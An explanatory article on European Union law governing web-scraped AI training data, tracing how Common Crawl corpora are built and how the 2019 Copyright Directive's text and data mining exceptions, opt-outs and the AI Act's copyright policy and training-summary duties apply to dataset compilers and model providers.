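# European Union rules on using web data to train AI, and their effects on dataset collection

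## Web-scraped training data and the European rules that apply to it

Web-scraped training data is text, images and other material that AI developers copy automatically from public web pages to train models. The copying is called web scraping, the program that does it is a crawler, and the finished collection is a training corpus. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, is trained on trillions of words, most of them from the web.

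In the European Union, authors have the right to decide who copies their work, so anyone who assembles a corpus needs their permission or a legal exception. The European Commission proposed such an exception in 2016, and the version adopted in 2019 permits text and data mining (automated analysis of digital text and data to find patterns, trends and correlations) under certain conditions. As of December 2026, the Commission is preparing a further reform. How far any of these rules applies depends first on what physically happens to a web page when it is used to train a model.

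### From web page to model

Many text corpora are built from the archive of Common Crawl, a US non-profit that has crawled the web since 2008 and gives its data away. The archive now exceeds 10 petabytes, or 10 million gigabytes. By the Mozilla Foundation's count, which Common Crawl cites, at least 64% of 47 large language models published between 2019 and 2023 used filtered versions of the archive.

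The organisation's crawler, CCBot, works through a list of addresses and gives priority to sites near the centre of the web's network of links. Common Crawl's *Frequently Asked Questions* describe the archive as a sample, because the crawler usually takes a random subset of a site's pages. CCBot obeys robots.txt, a text file in which a website's owner states which pages crawlers may fetch. According to the same document, two lines in that file are enough to block CCBot. Common Crawl never rewrites its raw files, so pages that CCBot captured before the block stay in the older releases.

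Common Crawl releases a new archive about once a month. *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (Paris, Nagel and colleagues, 2026) announces a release of 2.14 billion pages from 40.2 million hosts, which Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, collected in two weeks. Developers can download the full server responses (about 85 tebibytes after compression) or only the plain text (about 6 tebibytes).

*Olmo 3* (2025), a report by the US-based Allen Institute for AI on its open language model, gives counts for the later steps. The institute's engineers started with 252.6 billion documents from 104 Common Crawl releases and extracted the readable text from the surrounding code. Filters then removed spam and adult sites, documents that were too short or too long, repetitive pages and everything not in English, which left 38.8 billion documents. Two thirds of those were exact copies. The engineers removed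 these and then near-copies, such as the same article on two sites with different headers, which left 9.7 billion documents, under 4% of the original number. They sorted the remainder by topic and estimated quality, and 3.15 billion web documents reached the final mix.

Before training, software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each with a number. The model then repeatedly predicts the next token, and the training program adjusts the model's weights, the numbers it uses to make predictions, to reduce the errors. Web pages made up 76% of Olmo 3's 5.93 trillion tokens. This way of preparing web data is fairly standard. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) describes the same extraction, cleaning and removal of duplicates for Common Crawl data up to October 2025, within a corpus of 20.7 trillion tokens.

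Copies arise at almost every step.

| Step | What happens | Where a copy arises |
|---|---|---|
| Crawl | The crawler requests a page and saves the server's response | On the crawler operator's servers |
| Download | A developer fetches the archive files | On the developer's machines |
| Text extraction | A program discards code and menus | In a new file of plain text |
| Filtering and removal of duplicates | Programs discard most documents | In new files, for the documents that survive |
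| Storage and release | The developer keeps the corpus and may publish it | In backups, and on the machine of everyone who downloads it |
| Splitting into tokens | Software turns the text into numbers | In a coded version that software can turn back into text |
| Training | The model processes the tokens in batches | Briefly in memory; whether the finished model also contains copies is disputed |

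The crawler and the developer copy a page before a filter discards it, so the legal question of permission applies to all 252.6 billion documents, not just the few used to train the model.

Releasing a corpus lets more parties hold copies of the web pages in it. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025) turned almost 100 Common Crawl releases into *FineWeb2*, a publicly downloadable 20-terabyte corpus of 5 billion documents in over 1,000 languages. A blog post can therefore be stored on the servers of its author, Common Crawl, the dataset host and any number of developers unknown to the author. FineWeb2's open licence covers the collection as a database but grants no rights in the individual pages.

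Compilers of image datasets often publish only a table of picture addresses and captions, as the German non-profit LAION did with its well-known collections. The compiler searches web pages for captioned pictures and usually downloads each one once to check that the caption fits. Anyone who wants to train on the dataset then runs a program that downloads the pictures from the original sites, so each user makes a new set of copies. Two users seldom get the same set, because pictures disappear from the web between downloads. Site owners can still refuse these later downloads, which they cannot do once a text corpus is in circulation.

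### How the EU makes and interprets its laws

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes laws. The directly elected European Parliament and the Council, made up of ministers from the national governments, amend and adopt them together, usually as regulations or directives. A regulation, such as the AI Act of 2024, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, applies as written in every member state. A directive sets a result that each member state must achieve through its own legislation, so the wording varies between countries. EU copyright law consists mostly of directives, so a company that scrapes the web across the EU deals with 27 similar but not identical copyright statutes.

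The Court of Justice of the EU, in Luxembourg, keeps national courts' interpretations of EU law consistent. When national judges are unsure what an EU rule means, they can pause the case and ask the Court. The Court interprets the rule, and the national judge then applies that interpretation to the facts.

The European Court of Justice's *Infopaq v DDF* (2009) is the early ruling that comes closest to web scraping. Infopaq, a Danish media-monitoring company, scanned newspapers and used software to search them for words that interested its customers. In 2005 the Danish newspaper publishers' association found out and objected. Denmark's supreme court eventually referred thirteen questions to the Court. An Advocate General, who advises the Court but does not bind it, gave her opinion in February 2009, and the judgment followed in July. The Court held that "copying part of a work" has one meaning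 throughout the EU, rejecting Austria's argument that each state could define it for itself. The ruling came about four years after the first complaint, a long time in a field where developers train new models every few months.

### The rights attached to a single page

When a news article includes a photograph, the journalist and the photographer (or whoever acquired their rights) hold copyright. The European Union's *Directive 2001/29/EC* (2001) requires member states to give authors an exclusive right over "temporary or permanent" reproduction by any means, in whole or in part. Under that wording, nearly every row of the table above describes a reproduction. De la Vega (2026) likewise writes of "massive acts of reproduction" in *Copyright and AI training*, a report for the European Audiovisual Observatory.

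Copyright covers the author's own intellectual creation, meaning the choice, sequence and combination of words, but not facts or single words. Infopaq's software kept each search word with the five words before and after it. The European Court of Justice ruled that even such an 11-word extract can be a partial reproduction if it expresses the author's creation, which the national court must decide. It added that many short extracts together may reconstitute long passages. Cutting pages into fragments therefore does not avoid copyright.

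A database right may also protect the publisher's archive. The European Union's *Directive 96/9/EC on the legal protection of databases* (1996) lets whoever has made a substantial investment in obtaining, verifying or presenting a database's contents stop others from extracting or re-using all or a substantial part of them, even if the individual entries are bare facts. Boiko (2026) points out in *Legality and Challenges of Web Scraping Databases in the European Union* that international copyright treaties contain no such right.

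The database right's protection against crawlers is less clear than the text suggests. In *CV-Online Latvia v Melons* (2021), the Court of Justice of the EU considered a search engine for job advertisements that had copied and indexed a competitor's site. The court classed this as extraction and re-use, but held that the site's owner could forbid it only if it threatened the income meant to recoup the investment in the database. A newspaper could perhaps show such a threat if its readers turned to a chatbot instead, but this would be much harder for one site among the 40 million in a crawl.

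Article 15 of the 2019 copyright directive also lets press publishers control how internet services use their publications online for two years after publication, except for hyperlinks and very short extracts. In May 2026, in a case Meta had brought against the Italian communications regulator, the Court of Justice held that member states may not reduce this right to a claim for money. De la Vega reports that publishers must keep the power to prohibit such use.

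The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU law on personal data, also applies to information about the people named in the article, regardless of who owns the text. The 2001 directive expressly leaves data protection law unaffected. A licence from the newspaper therefore does not resolve any questions under the GDPR.

Finally, a site's terms of use are a matter of contract. In *Ryanair v PR Aviation* (2015), listed in IPPT's *Database Rights*, the Court held that the database directive does not stop an owner from using a contract to restrict the use of a database that neither copyright nor the database right protects. A site with no intellectual property in its data can therefore still have a contractual claim against a scraper. National law determines whether an operator whose crawler never clicks "I agree" has entered into a contract.

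All of these interests still apply when a page is open to everyone. Under European Union law, a publisher who puts an article online without a paywall keeps the right to control how others make it available. Online publication has no equivalent to the first authorised sale of a printed book, which ends the author's control over resale of that copy. Even after that sale, the buyer may not freely photocopy the book. The job advertisements in the Latvian case were also freely accessible. "Publicly accessible" means only that a crawler can technically fetch a page, and until 2019 keeping a copy usually required consent.

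### The law before 2019

The 2001 directive contains a closed list of exceptions to the reproduction right. Only one, for temporary copies, was compulsory for all member states. In the Infopaq case, the European Court of Justice divided this exception into five conditions: the copy must be temporary; it must be transient or incidental; it must be an integral and essential part of a technological process; its sole purpose must be to enable a network transmission by an intermediary or a lawful use of the work; and it must have no economic significance of its own. A copy must meet all five conditions, and the Court interprets them strictly.

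Legislators wrote the exception for temporary copies with web browsing and caching in mind, but Infopaq's process resembled a small text-mining pipeline. It scanned a page, converted the image to text, searched the text, kept an extract and printed it. The Court accepted that the image and text files might be transient, provided the computer deleted them automatically, not at someone's discretion, once they had served their purpose. The printout was not transient because it would last until a person threw it away, and that alone meant the whole process needed the publishers' consent.

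A training corpus is less likely to qualify for the exception for temporary copies, because developers store it for years, filter it again for the next model and sometimes publish it, rather than deleting it automatically. The short-lived copies in memory during training are more likely to qualify, but they are of little use without the stored files they come from. The exception also applies only to the reproduction right in the 2001 directive, which did not change the database right.

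A second exception covered teaching and scientific research with a non-commercial purpose. Eligibility depended on the activity, so a privately funded laboratory could qualify and a university working on a commercial product could not. Each member state chose whether to adopt the exception and in what form, and few considered mining when they did. Some later passed specific rules for it. The United Kingdom, then a member, allowed copying for computational analysis in non-commercial research from 2014, France legislated for public research in 2016, and a German exception for non-commercial research took effect in 2018. Most states had nothing comparable, and none of these three laws gave companies a mining exception of their own.

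Each country's copyright law governs the copies made there. A German university that built a corpus under its national exception in 2018 might not have known whether a partner in another member state could legally download it. Common Crawl keeps its archive in Virginia, where US law governs the copies, but a company that downloaded the files to a server in Paris made new copies under French law. A cautious commercial developer in Europe would have assumed that every protected page needed a licence, but nobody can negotiate licences with the owners of tens of millions of sites.

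## 2016 to 2021: the Copyright Directive permits text and data mining

The European Commission's first response to the licensing problem, its *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (14 September 2016), would have required every member state to let research organisations copy protected works for text and data mining. It gave companies no exception of their own. The resulting law, the 2019 Copyright Directive, added a second exception that anyone can use, and commercial AI developers in Europe now rely mainly on that one.

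### How the second exception entered the text

Before it wrote the proposal, the Commission compared four options: self-regulation by industry, a compulsory exception for non-commercial research, one that also covered commercial research but only by certain organisations, and one for everybody. It chose the third as "the most proportionate one".

Publishers wanted licences to keep governing text and data mining. They had defended that position in 2013 at Licences for Europe, a series of talks convened by the Commission. Research and library groups had walked out of the sessions on mining because licensing was the only solution on offer. Researchers now found the proposal too weak. Intellectual Property Watch reported in *Research Groups Seek Stronger Protections In EU Copyright Reform Proposal* (2017) that five research organisations had asked lawmakers in January 2017 to rethink the mining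 provisions.

Businesses had a different complaint, that the proposed exception did little for them. In 2015 the Commission had promised a favourable environment for start-ups and small firms, but the copyright blog IPKat remarked in *An EU text and data mining exception* (2017) that the proposal largely left them out. Technology companies joined universities and libraries in a lobby group, the European Alliance for Research Excellence, to get the exception widened. CSC, Finland's computing centre for science, asked in its *Proposal for a directive of the European Parliament and the Council* for the exception to extend "all the way to commercial actors". A critique by academics at the Max Planck Institute in Munich, edited by Hilty and Moscon (2017), went further and proposed treating mining as a normal use of a work.

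The second exception first appeared in the Council in the autumn of 2017, while Estonia chaired the national governments' working party. The Council of the European Union's progress report (2017) describes a new Article 3a, under which member states could choose to let anyone mine works unless the rightsholder had expressly reserved that use. The article covered only temporary copies, so it would not have applied to a corpus that a developer stores for years. It was meant for cases such as mining openly available web content, where short-lived copies might not meet all five conditions of the older exception for temporary copies. A number of governments supported the idea and a couple opposed it.

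Communia (2018), an association that campaigns for the public domain, blamed a "mediterranean maximalist coalition" of governments for the narrow research exception and credited "more forward-looking Member States" with the optional one. The European Parliament's draft compromise amendments of June 2018, *Proposal for a Directive on Copyright in the Digital Single Market* (2018), also already included the optional exception, as Article 3a. Parliament adopted its position on 12 September, according to its *Copyright in the digital single market* (2018). IFLA, the international library federation, reported in *The European Parliament's position on the Digital Single Market Directive* (2018) that the research exception now covered libraries and heritage institutions, and that member states could still choose not to adopt the exception open to everyone.

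Parliament, Council and Commission then negotiated in private. Their working table of October 2018, the *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2018), compares their versions. The Council's text included the word "temporary", which Parliament's omitted. Both let member states decide whether to adopt the exception ("may provide"). The Commission, which had chosen not to propose an exception for everybody two years earlier, now suggested making it mandatory ("shall provide").

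By 10 December 2018, the negotiators' draft had dropped "temporary" and allowed users to keep copies for as long as the mining required (Council of the European Union, 2018). Negotiators took longer to choose between "may" and "shall". On 17 January 2019, the Council's presidency asked the governments to let it accept a compulsory exception if Parliament wanted one. The Commission's reason for making the exception compulsory was to avoid fragmenting the single market (Council of the European Union, 2019). Negotiators reached a deal on 13 February, Parliament approved it on 26 March and the Council on 15 April.

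Without those two late changes, few companies could have used the general exception for a training corpus, and only in some countries. Most of the political fight was about other articles, which covered press publishers' rights and the liability of platforms such as YouTube for their users' uploads.

### The conditions of Articles 3 and 4

The final text, *Directive (EU) 2019/790 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), contains the research exception in Article 3 and the general exception in Article 4. The numbered recitals before the articles are not binding on their own, but courts use them to interpret the articles.

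| Condition | Article 3: research exception | Article 4: general exception |
|---|---|---|
| Who | Research organisations and cultural heritage institutions | Anyone |
| Purpose | Mining for scientific research | Mining for any purpose |
| Access | Lawful | Lawful |
| Material | Works, databases, press publications | The same, plus software |
| Keeping copies | For research, including checking results | As long as mining requires |
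| Security | "Appropriate level of security" | No express rule |
| Contract terms against mining | Unenforceable | Can be enforceable |
| Opt-out by the rightsholder | None | Yes, if express and appropriate |

The exceptions in Articles 3 and 4 both cover extraction from databases as well as copying, whereas the earlier exception for temporary copies did not cover extraction. Article 4 also covers the rights in computer programs, which Article 3 does not mention. A university that collects source code to train a coding model therefore has to rely on Article 4 and respect opt-outs.

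Under recital 14, a university has lawful access to content it subscribes to, open-access publications and content that is "freely available online". Recital 18 likewise includes works available to the public online. Bypassing a paywall is not lawful access. It is less clear whether access to pirated copies on open sites is lawful. In *Copyright Exceptions and Fair Use Defences for AI Training Done for "Research" and "Learning"*, Rosati (2025) argues that access is lawful only if the rightsholder or the law authorised the publication. She cites *ACI Adam*, a 2014 judgment in which the Court of Justice refused to apply the private copying exception to copies from unlawful sources. Rosati, a law professor in Stockholm, wrote the study at the request of IFPI, the record industry's federation. Her argument is serious, but her test would be hard to meet when crawling 40 million sites, because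 a crawler cannot detect whether the person who posted a text had permission.

Research organisations may keep their copies for research, including to let others verify results, and must store them securely. The Council had wanted a time limit, and Parliament had suggested that trusted bodies might hold the copies. The final article includes neither provision, though recital 15 lets member states appoint such bodies. Article 4 allows retention only "for as long as is necessary" for mining. The directive does not settle whether a company may keep an archive between training one model and the next.

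Publishers may protect their servers against heavy traffic from researchers, for example by checking IP addresses, but only as far as security requires. They cannot forbid the mining by contract, because Article 7 makes any term that conflicts with the research exception unenforceable. Article 7 does not cover Article 4, so a licence that bans mining can bind a company but not a university.

Rosati would let the conditions under which a rightsholder publishes a work determine whether access to it is lawful. Taken far enough, this would let rightsholders ban mining by contract again. Wolters Kluwer's *The New Copyright Directive*, a commentary on a specialist copyright blog, argues instead that the access condition does not let rightsholders prohibit mining in their terms.

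Rightsholders can opt out only under Article 4, the general exception. It applies unless they have expressly reserved the use "in an appropriate manner, such as machine-readable means" for content on the public web. "Such as" suggests that other means might be acceptable, but Recital 18 treats machine-readable means as the only appropriate ones for online content. It says these include metadata and the "terms and conditions of a website or a service". The terms and conditions were a late addition, as the December 2018 draft mentioned only machine-readable metadata. The directive does not explain how a clause in ordinary prose can be machine-readable, and much of the later argument over opt-out formats starts from the reference to terms and conditions.

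For content that is not on the public web, a contract or a unilateral declaration can be enough to opt out of text and data mining. The directive has no rule for a rightsholder who opts out after a crawler has copied the page. Under its plain wording, each new copy needs its own exception, so a developer who downloads an old Common Crawl release today should probably check for current opt-outs, which the old files do not contain.

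Under Recital 17, member states should not make users pay compensation under the mining "exceptions", in the plural, on the grounds that only research bodies benefit and any harm is therefore minimal. That reasoning dates from the research exception and does not fit Article 4, which is not limited to research bodies.

### Research organisations, their partners and shared corpora

A research organisation is a university (including its libraries), a research institute or another body whose primary goal is research, or education that includes research. It must work on a not-for-profit basis, reinvest all its profits in research, or have a public-interest mission that a member state recognises. Hospitals that do research can qualify. A body does not qualify if a company has decisive influence over it and could get preferential access to its results. Parliament wanted the word "significant" instead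 of "decisive", which might have excluded a laboratory that depends on one company's computing power. Decisive influence is closer to control, for instance through shares or membership.

The directive does not define scientific research, although under recital 12 it covers both the natural and the human sciences. Rosati proposes defining it as systematic inquiry, by scientific methods, that aims at new knowledge. She doubts that crawling or building a dataset qualifies, since neither produces knowledge by itself. This reading is hard to reconcile with Article 3, which exempts copies that an organisation makes "in order to carry out" mining, because those copies have to exist before the mining can produce anything. Research with a commercial aim can also qualify, since the option that the Commission chose in 2016 expressly allowed it, but restricted who could do it.

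Research organisations keep the exception when they work with companies. If a university and an AI company build a corpus of medical web pages for a joint study, Recital 11 lets the university rely on its partner "for carrying out text and data mining", including with the partner's tools. Rosati reads this as allowing the university to borrow the tools but requiring it to do the mining itself. The more natural reading is that the company's engineers may run the crawler on the university's behalf. There is less doubt that if the company trains its own commercial chatbot on the files, it is no longer working for the university and must rely on Article 4 and respect the opt-outs.

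Neither exception allows anyone to publish a corpus, because both cover only copying and extraction, and offering files for public download involves a separate right. Rosati reaches the same conclusion and adds that a research organisation may not give its copies to third parties. For peer review and joint research, recital 15 refers to the older, optional research exception of 2001. A public release of page text such as FineWeb2 would therefore need another legal basis wherever EU law applies. LAION's lists of image URLs avoid most of this problem, although the captions are still copied text.

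### National laws from June 2021

Member states had until 7 June 2021 to write the directive into national law. Germany, the Netherlands and Hungary were among the few that met the deadline, and in July the Commission opened infringement proceedings against 23 of the 27. Poland was the last to do so, in September 2024. A directive does not by itself give one private party rights against another, so until then a company that copied pages onto a server in Warsaw could not rely on Article 4 alone against a Polish publisher.

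The German statute gives researchers more freedom than the directive requires. It extends the research exception to individual researchers with no commercial purpose. It also lets research organisations share their copies with a defined circle of people for joint research, and with third parties who check the quality of the work. Companies must delete their copies once they no longer need them for mining.

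National laws also differ on the opt-out. In Germany, an opt-out for online works is effective only if it is machine-readable. A French decree of June 2022 lets rightsholders opt out by any means without giving reasons, and for online content it lists both machine-readable methods and a site's terms of use. A cautious dataset builder in France therefore had to assume that a sentence in the terms of use could be a valid opt-out, while the German statute appeared to require one that a program could detect.

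Cross-border text and data mining projects have to compare national laws, because Articles 3 and 4 of the directive don't treat mining as taking place in a single country. A consortium with servers in four countries has to satisfy four statutes. Article 5, by contrast, treats the use of works in online teaching as taking place only in the country where the school or university is established.

### Whether the lawmakers of 2019 had generative AI in mind

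Articles 3 and 4 and their recitals do not mention artificial intelligence. Opponents of unlicensed training argue that the lawmakers were thinking of software that searches large collections for facts, such as links between genes and diseases in medical journals, not systems that write articles or compose music.

The directive's definition of text and data mining is the best evidence that the term covers AI training. It includes "any automated analytical technique" that analyses digital text and data to generate information. The Commission's 2016 proposal gave examples of this information, "such as patterns, trends and correlations". Parliament asked to replace "such as" with "including, but not limited to", and the final text follows that request. Training fits the definition fairly well, since a model's weights record statistical regularities in the text. Recital 18 also lists "the development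 of new applications or technologies" among the purposes of mining. Parliament also requested the statement in recital 3 that legislation should be "future-proof".

Rosati objects that mining may be only one part of training. Recital 8 refers to "gaining new knowledge and discovering new trends", whereas a chatbot developer wants a product that writes text and uses the information in the weights only as a means to that end. But Article 4 does not limit the ultimate purpose of the mining. A narrower version of her objection is more persuasive. The exception covers the copying needed for analysis, and any other use of the works, such as reproducing passages in a chatbot's answers, needs its own justification.

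In May 2018, Communia complained that the narrow research exception would damage the EU's ambitions in "machine learning and artificial intelligence". Machine learning was therefore part of the public debate, but as far as the negotiating papers show, the debate did not cover chatbots that compete with the writers whose work they were trained on. OpenAI announced GPT-2, an early model that could write passable paragraphs, on 14 February 2019, one day after the negotiators settled the text.

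In February 2024 Poland's culture ministry published a draft law that excluded the training of generative models from the mining exceptions, on the ground that this use had not been foreseen. It later removed the exclusion. The Court of Justice interprets EU rules by their wording, context and purpose, so a rule can cover a technology that nobody foresaw.

Article 7 of the directive subjects both mining exceptions to the three-step test, a limit that international treaties place on copyright exceptions. An exception may apply only in certain special cases, must not conflict with the normal exploitation of the work, and must not unreasonably harm the rightsholder's legitimate interests. Courts apply the steps in that order, and failing any one of them rules out the exception. According to Rosati, a use conflicts with normal exploitation when it competes economically with the ways rightsholders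 normally earn money from a work. Her example is a model that trains on millions of recordings and then produces music in competition with the record labels.

The obvious reply is that rights holders can opt out. A record label that sells training licences can reserve its rights, and the exception then no longer applies to its recordings. The strength of this reply depends on whether opt-outs work in practice. It is weaker for a photographer whose pictures appear on other people's websites, and for works that developers copied before their owners had heard of the option. The test therefore seems more likely to narrow Article 4 in particular cases than to exclude generative AI from it altogether.

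The opt-out raises a problem under the Berne Convention of 1886, the main international copyright treaty. Article 5(2) of the convention provides that the enjoyment and exercise of authors' rights "shall not be subject to any formality", such as registration. Critics say Article 4 of the directive imposes a formality, because authors lose control over copying for mining unless they post a notice in a suitable format.

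Defenders answer that the ban concerns the conditions for having copyright, while Article 4, like every exception, limits the scope of copyright. Authors are better off with an exception they can opt out of than with one they can't, such as Article 3. The convention itself contains a similar exception in Article 10bis, which allows countries to let newspapers reprint articles on current economic, political or religious topics unless the right to do so is "expressly reserved".

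That precedent covers a small class of works, and the Court of Justice has taken the ban on formalities seriously. In *Soulier and Doke* (2016), it ruled against a French scheme that allowed a collecting society to license digital editions of out-of-print books unless the author objected within six months. But the French scheme had no basis in the EU's list of exceptions, whereas Article 4 is itself an EU exception, so the Berne argument is unlikely to invalidate it. The argument is stronger against strict rules on the format of opt-outs, because the more technical skill an opt-out requires, the more it resembles the formalities that the convention forbids.

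## 2021 to 2024: training data enters the AI Act

The Copyright Directive did not settle whether training a generative model counts as text and data mining. The next EU law that bears on training data, the AI Act, did not address the question in its first draft. The European Commission adopted that draft on 21 April 2021, according to the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*. It banned a few uses of AI and imposed strict duties on "high-risk" ones, such as software that ranks job applicants. Training data for high-risk systems had to be relevant and representative, but developers did not have to show that the data's authors had permitted the copying, so the proposal added nothing to copyright law for someone assembling a web corpus.

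### How ChatGPT changed the bill

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and the national governments in the Council adopted their position on the bill six days later. By then they had added an article on general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can serve many purposes. Creative Commons, the non-profit behind a widely used set of open licences, explained in *As European Council Adopts AI Act Position, Questions Remain on GPAI* (2022) that the article extended many high-risk requirements to these systems and left the details to later Commission rules. The article contained no copyright duty either.

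The European Parliament drafted its version in the spring of 2023, when millions of people were already using chatbots. It wanted to regulate the underlying models, which it called foundation models, before anyone built them into products. The draft wording, published by the law firm Freshfields, would have required developers of generative AI models, and anyone who specialised a foundation model into a generative system, to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of how they had used copyrighted training data. Parliament adopted this position on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*.

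João Pedro Quintais, a copyright scholar at the University of Amsterdam, had already criticised an earlier draft that lacked the words "sufficiently detailed". In Wolters Kluwer's *Generative AI, Copyright and the AI Act* he called the duty "impossible to comply with". Copyright arises as soon as someone writes an original text, and no register lists the protected works. A developer with three billion web documents would have had to work out which were original enough to be protected and which were so old that their copyright had expired. The only safe course would have been to treat nearly every page as protected and record where each came from.

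Industry objected too. Knowledge Ecology International's *New EU AI legislation* quotes company representatives who called the transparency requirements "technically infeasible". Creative Commons gave the requirements qualified support in *European Parliament Gives Green Light to AI Act* (2023), because rightsholders who knew what was in a corpus could better use their right to opt out.

Spain, which then chaired the Council, sent the other governments a compromise on 28 November 2023 that added a duty to honour those opt-outs, which Parliament's draft had lacked. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023) would require developers of general-purpose AI models to have a policy "to identify and respect" reservations under Article 4(3) of the Copyright Directive. Under the compromise, the summary also had to describe "the content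 used for training", whether or not it was protected by copyright, so nobody would have to sort protected pages from unprotected ones.

This draft mattered much more to corpus builders than Parliament's did. A model developer who downloaded someone else's corpus would now want to know which pages carried an opt-out, and corpora such as those derived from Common Crawl did not record that.

Negotiators reached a deal on 9 December 2023 after three days of talks, according to the Council of the EU's *Artificial intelligence act* (2023). Parliament approved the text on 13 March 2024, the Council approved it on 21 May, and the EU's Official Journal published it on 12 July, according to European Sources Online. The duties for model developers have applied since 2 August 2025. Developers whose models were on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission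 (2025).

### The copyright policy

Article 53(1)(c) of the final law requires providers (the companies or people that develop models and put them on the market) to have "a policy to comply with Union law on copyright and related rights". Related rights belong to people other than authors, such as record producers and press publishers. The policy must ensure that providers can "identify and comply with" opt-outs, "including through state-of-the-art technologies". The negotiators slightly tightened the November draft, which had required providers only to "respect" opt-outs and to use such technologies "where applicable". The consolidated text of July 2026, on the European Commission's *Article 53* page, has the same wording as the final law.

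The Act is less clear about how much the policy has to achieve. Quintais (2025), in *Copyright, the AI Act and Extraterritoriality*, considers whether a provider must comply fully, make reasonable efforts or simply have a document, and concludes that the wording suggests at least some real compliance is required. That seems right, since a company that ignores its own policy has not really "put in place" a policy. He also notes that the Copyright Directive, unlike the Act, does not mention state-of-the-art technologies, and infers that lawmakers expected technical standards for opt-outs. The duty covers all EU copyright law, so it might also require providers to stop their models from reproducing protected works in their answers, although Quintais finds this uncertain. The voluntary Code of Practice of 2025 added some detail.

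A provider that breaches Article 53 risks a fine from the Commission, but the breach is not in itself copyright infringement. An author can complain to the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models, but cannot sue under the AI Act and must base any infringement claim on copyright law. Quintais describes one way a breach could also lead to copyright liability. If a provider's crawler ignores a recognised opt-out format, a national court might treat this as a failure to respect a valid reservation. The general exception would then no longer cover the copying, and the rightsholder could sue for infringement.

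### The public summary

Article 53(1)(d) requires providers to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary about the content used for training", following a template from the AI Office. Under Recital 107 of the final text published by the Council of the EU, the summary should be "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed". Providers can list the main datasets, describe other sources in prose, and protect trade secrets.

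The final text requires much less disclosure than rightsholders might have hoped for from Parliament's draft. IFACCA's *Has copyright caught up with the AI Act?* (2023), a notice by the international federation of arts councils, described that draft as requiring disclosure of "any copyright materials" used in training. Under the final text, a photographer might learn that a model was trained on Common Crawl data. She would have to search Common Crawl's index to find out whether the archive contains her site, and she still would not know whether the developer's filters had kept her pages. The AI Office does not fill this gap, because its role under Recital 108 is to monitor whether providers have a policy and a summary, without a "work-by-work assessment" of the training data.

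The summary's main effect on corpus builders is that a public document may now name a dataset used to train a large model. Before 2025, companies could keep such use secret.

### Who is bound

Both duties apply to providers of general-purpose AI models, which the Act defines as models that can perform a wide range of distinct tasks. As a rough guide, Recital 98 states that a model should count if it has at least a billion parameters and was trained on a large amount of data by self-supervision. Predicting the next token of a web page is a form of self-supervision, so practically every large language model qualifies.

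| Activity | Policy and summary required? |
|---|---|
| Crawling the web or publishing a dataset | No |
| Putting a general-purpose model on the EU market | Yes |
| Doing so under a free and open-source licence | Yes |
| Adapting another provider's model | Only in exceptional cases, and then only for the adaptation |
| Building an application on another provider's model | No |
| Testing a model in-house before its release | No |
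| Developing a model solely for scientific research | No |

Quintais explains that the copyright duties in Article 53 of the AI Act do not apply to those who scrape content or compile datasets, because they are not model providers, although Articles 3 and 4 of the Copyright Directive still govern their copying. The European Commission (2026) confirmed in a reply to Parliament that the duties are "addressed to GPAI [general-purpose AI] model providers". Common Crawl and LAION therefore do not have to produce a copyright policy or a training-data summary for their datasets. An organisation that compiles a corpus and also trains a model on it, as the Allen Institute for AI did with Olmo 3, has to consider the two activities separately.

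The law affects dataset compilers indirectly, through the developers who use their data. In *All AIs on the EU AI Act's Copyright Provisions*, Scannell, an Irish lawyer who advises technology companies, describes a problem with corpora that non-profits build for research. A company that later trains a commercial model on them must honour opt-outs even if the compiler did not have to, but the opt-out notices are usually on the original websites and not in the dataset. Scannell doubts whether providers can go on using such datasets if they cannot check them for opt-outs. A company could look up each site's current robots.txt, but the file may have changed since the site was crawled.

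The AI Act's exemptions for research are separate from the research exception in copyright law. The Act excludes models developed and used solely for scientific research, and it does not apply to research and testing before a model's release. Recital 109 also exempts people who develop models for non-professional purposes, but encourages them to comply voluntarily. None of these exemptions gives permission to copy. A company whose experimental model falls outside the Act still needs the general copyright exception for the web pages it copies. A university may ignore opt-outs when it copies pages for a scientific study, but if it later puts the resulting model on the market, it becomes a provider and must adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training data.

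### Open-source models

While the bill was pending, open-source developers worried that a law written for large companies would also apply to people who published models online for free. Stability AI, the British company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, described the problem in *Grassroots innovation in open models*. The draft's recitals implied that a free model in an online repository was not on the market, but its articles expressly excluded models from the open-source exemption and counted almost any supply of a model to a user as putting it into service. Stability AI wanted the articles to match the recitals and the rules to exempt narrow models, such as those for weather forecasting.

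Dataset groups raised similar concerns. In July 2023, LAION and EleutherAI, the volunteer-founded group that compiled the Pile text corpus, published a position paper with Creative Commons, the code-sharing site GitHub, the model-sharing site Hugging Face and the think tank Open Future. They asked lawmakers to make clear that sharing open-source components in public repositories does not by itself trigger the Act's duties, and to keep the requirements for foundation models proportionate to the developer.

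For a few days, it seemed that open-source developers might get a broader exemption. In a November 2023 paper, Spain asked the other governments whether they could exempt open-source models from the Act altogether, unless a model posed a systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale dangers from the most capable models. Most open-source developers would then not have needed a copyright policy or a summary of their training data.

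The final law has a narrower exemption for open-source providers. Article 53(2) exempts them from documenting the model for the authorities and for companies that build on it, but they must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. According to recital 104, these duties remain because publishing a model under an open licence "does not necessarily reveal substantial information" about its training data, which is a fair description of common practice. To qualify for the exemption, a provider must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, but can keep the corpus secret. The licence must let others use, modify and redistribute the model, and under recital 103, providers who charge for access do not qualify.

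In *Open Source and AI*, the French consultancy inno3 calls the Act's exclusion of open-source AI "largely formal" because the two copyright duties still apply. It also warns of "open washing", in which companies call a model open but restrict its use in the licence. A volunteer group building a corpus therefore faces the same two questions about its data as a large company, although recital 109 allows small companies simplified ways to answer them.

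It is unclear how far these obligations apply to hobbyists and non-profits. A model is on the market only if someone supplies it "in the course of a commercial activity", which can include supplying it for free. A start-up that gives its model away to attract customers for its other services is therefore probably covered, but a volunteer project with no commercial activity may not be.

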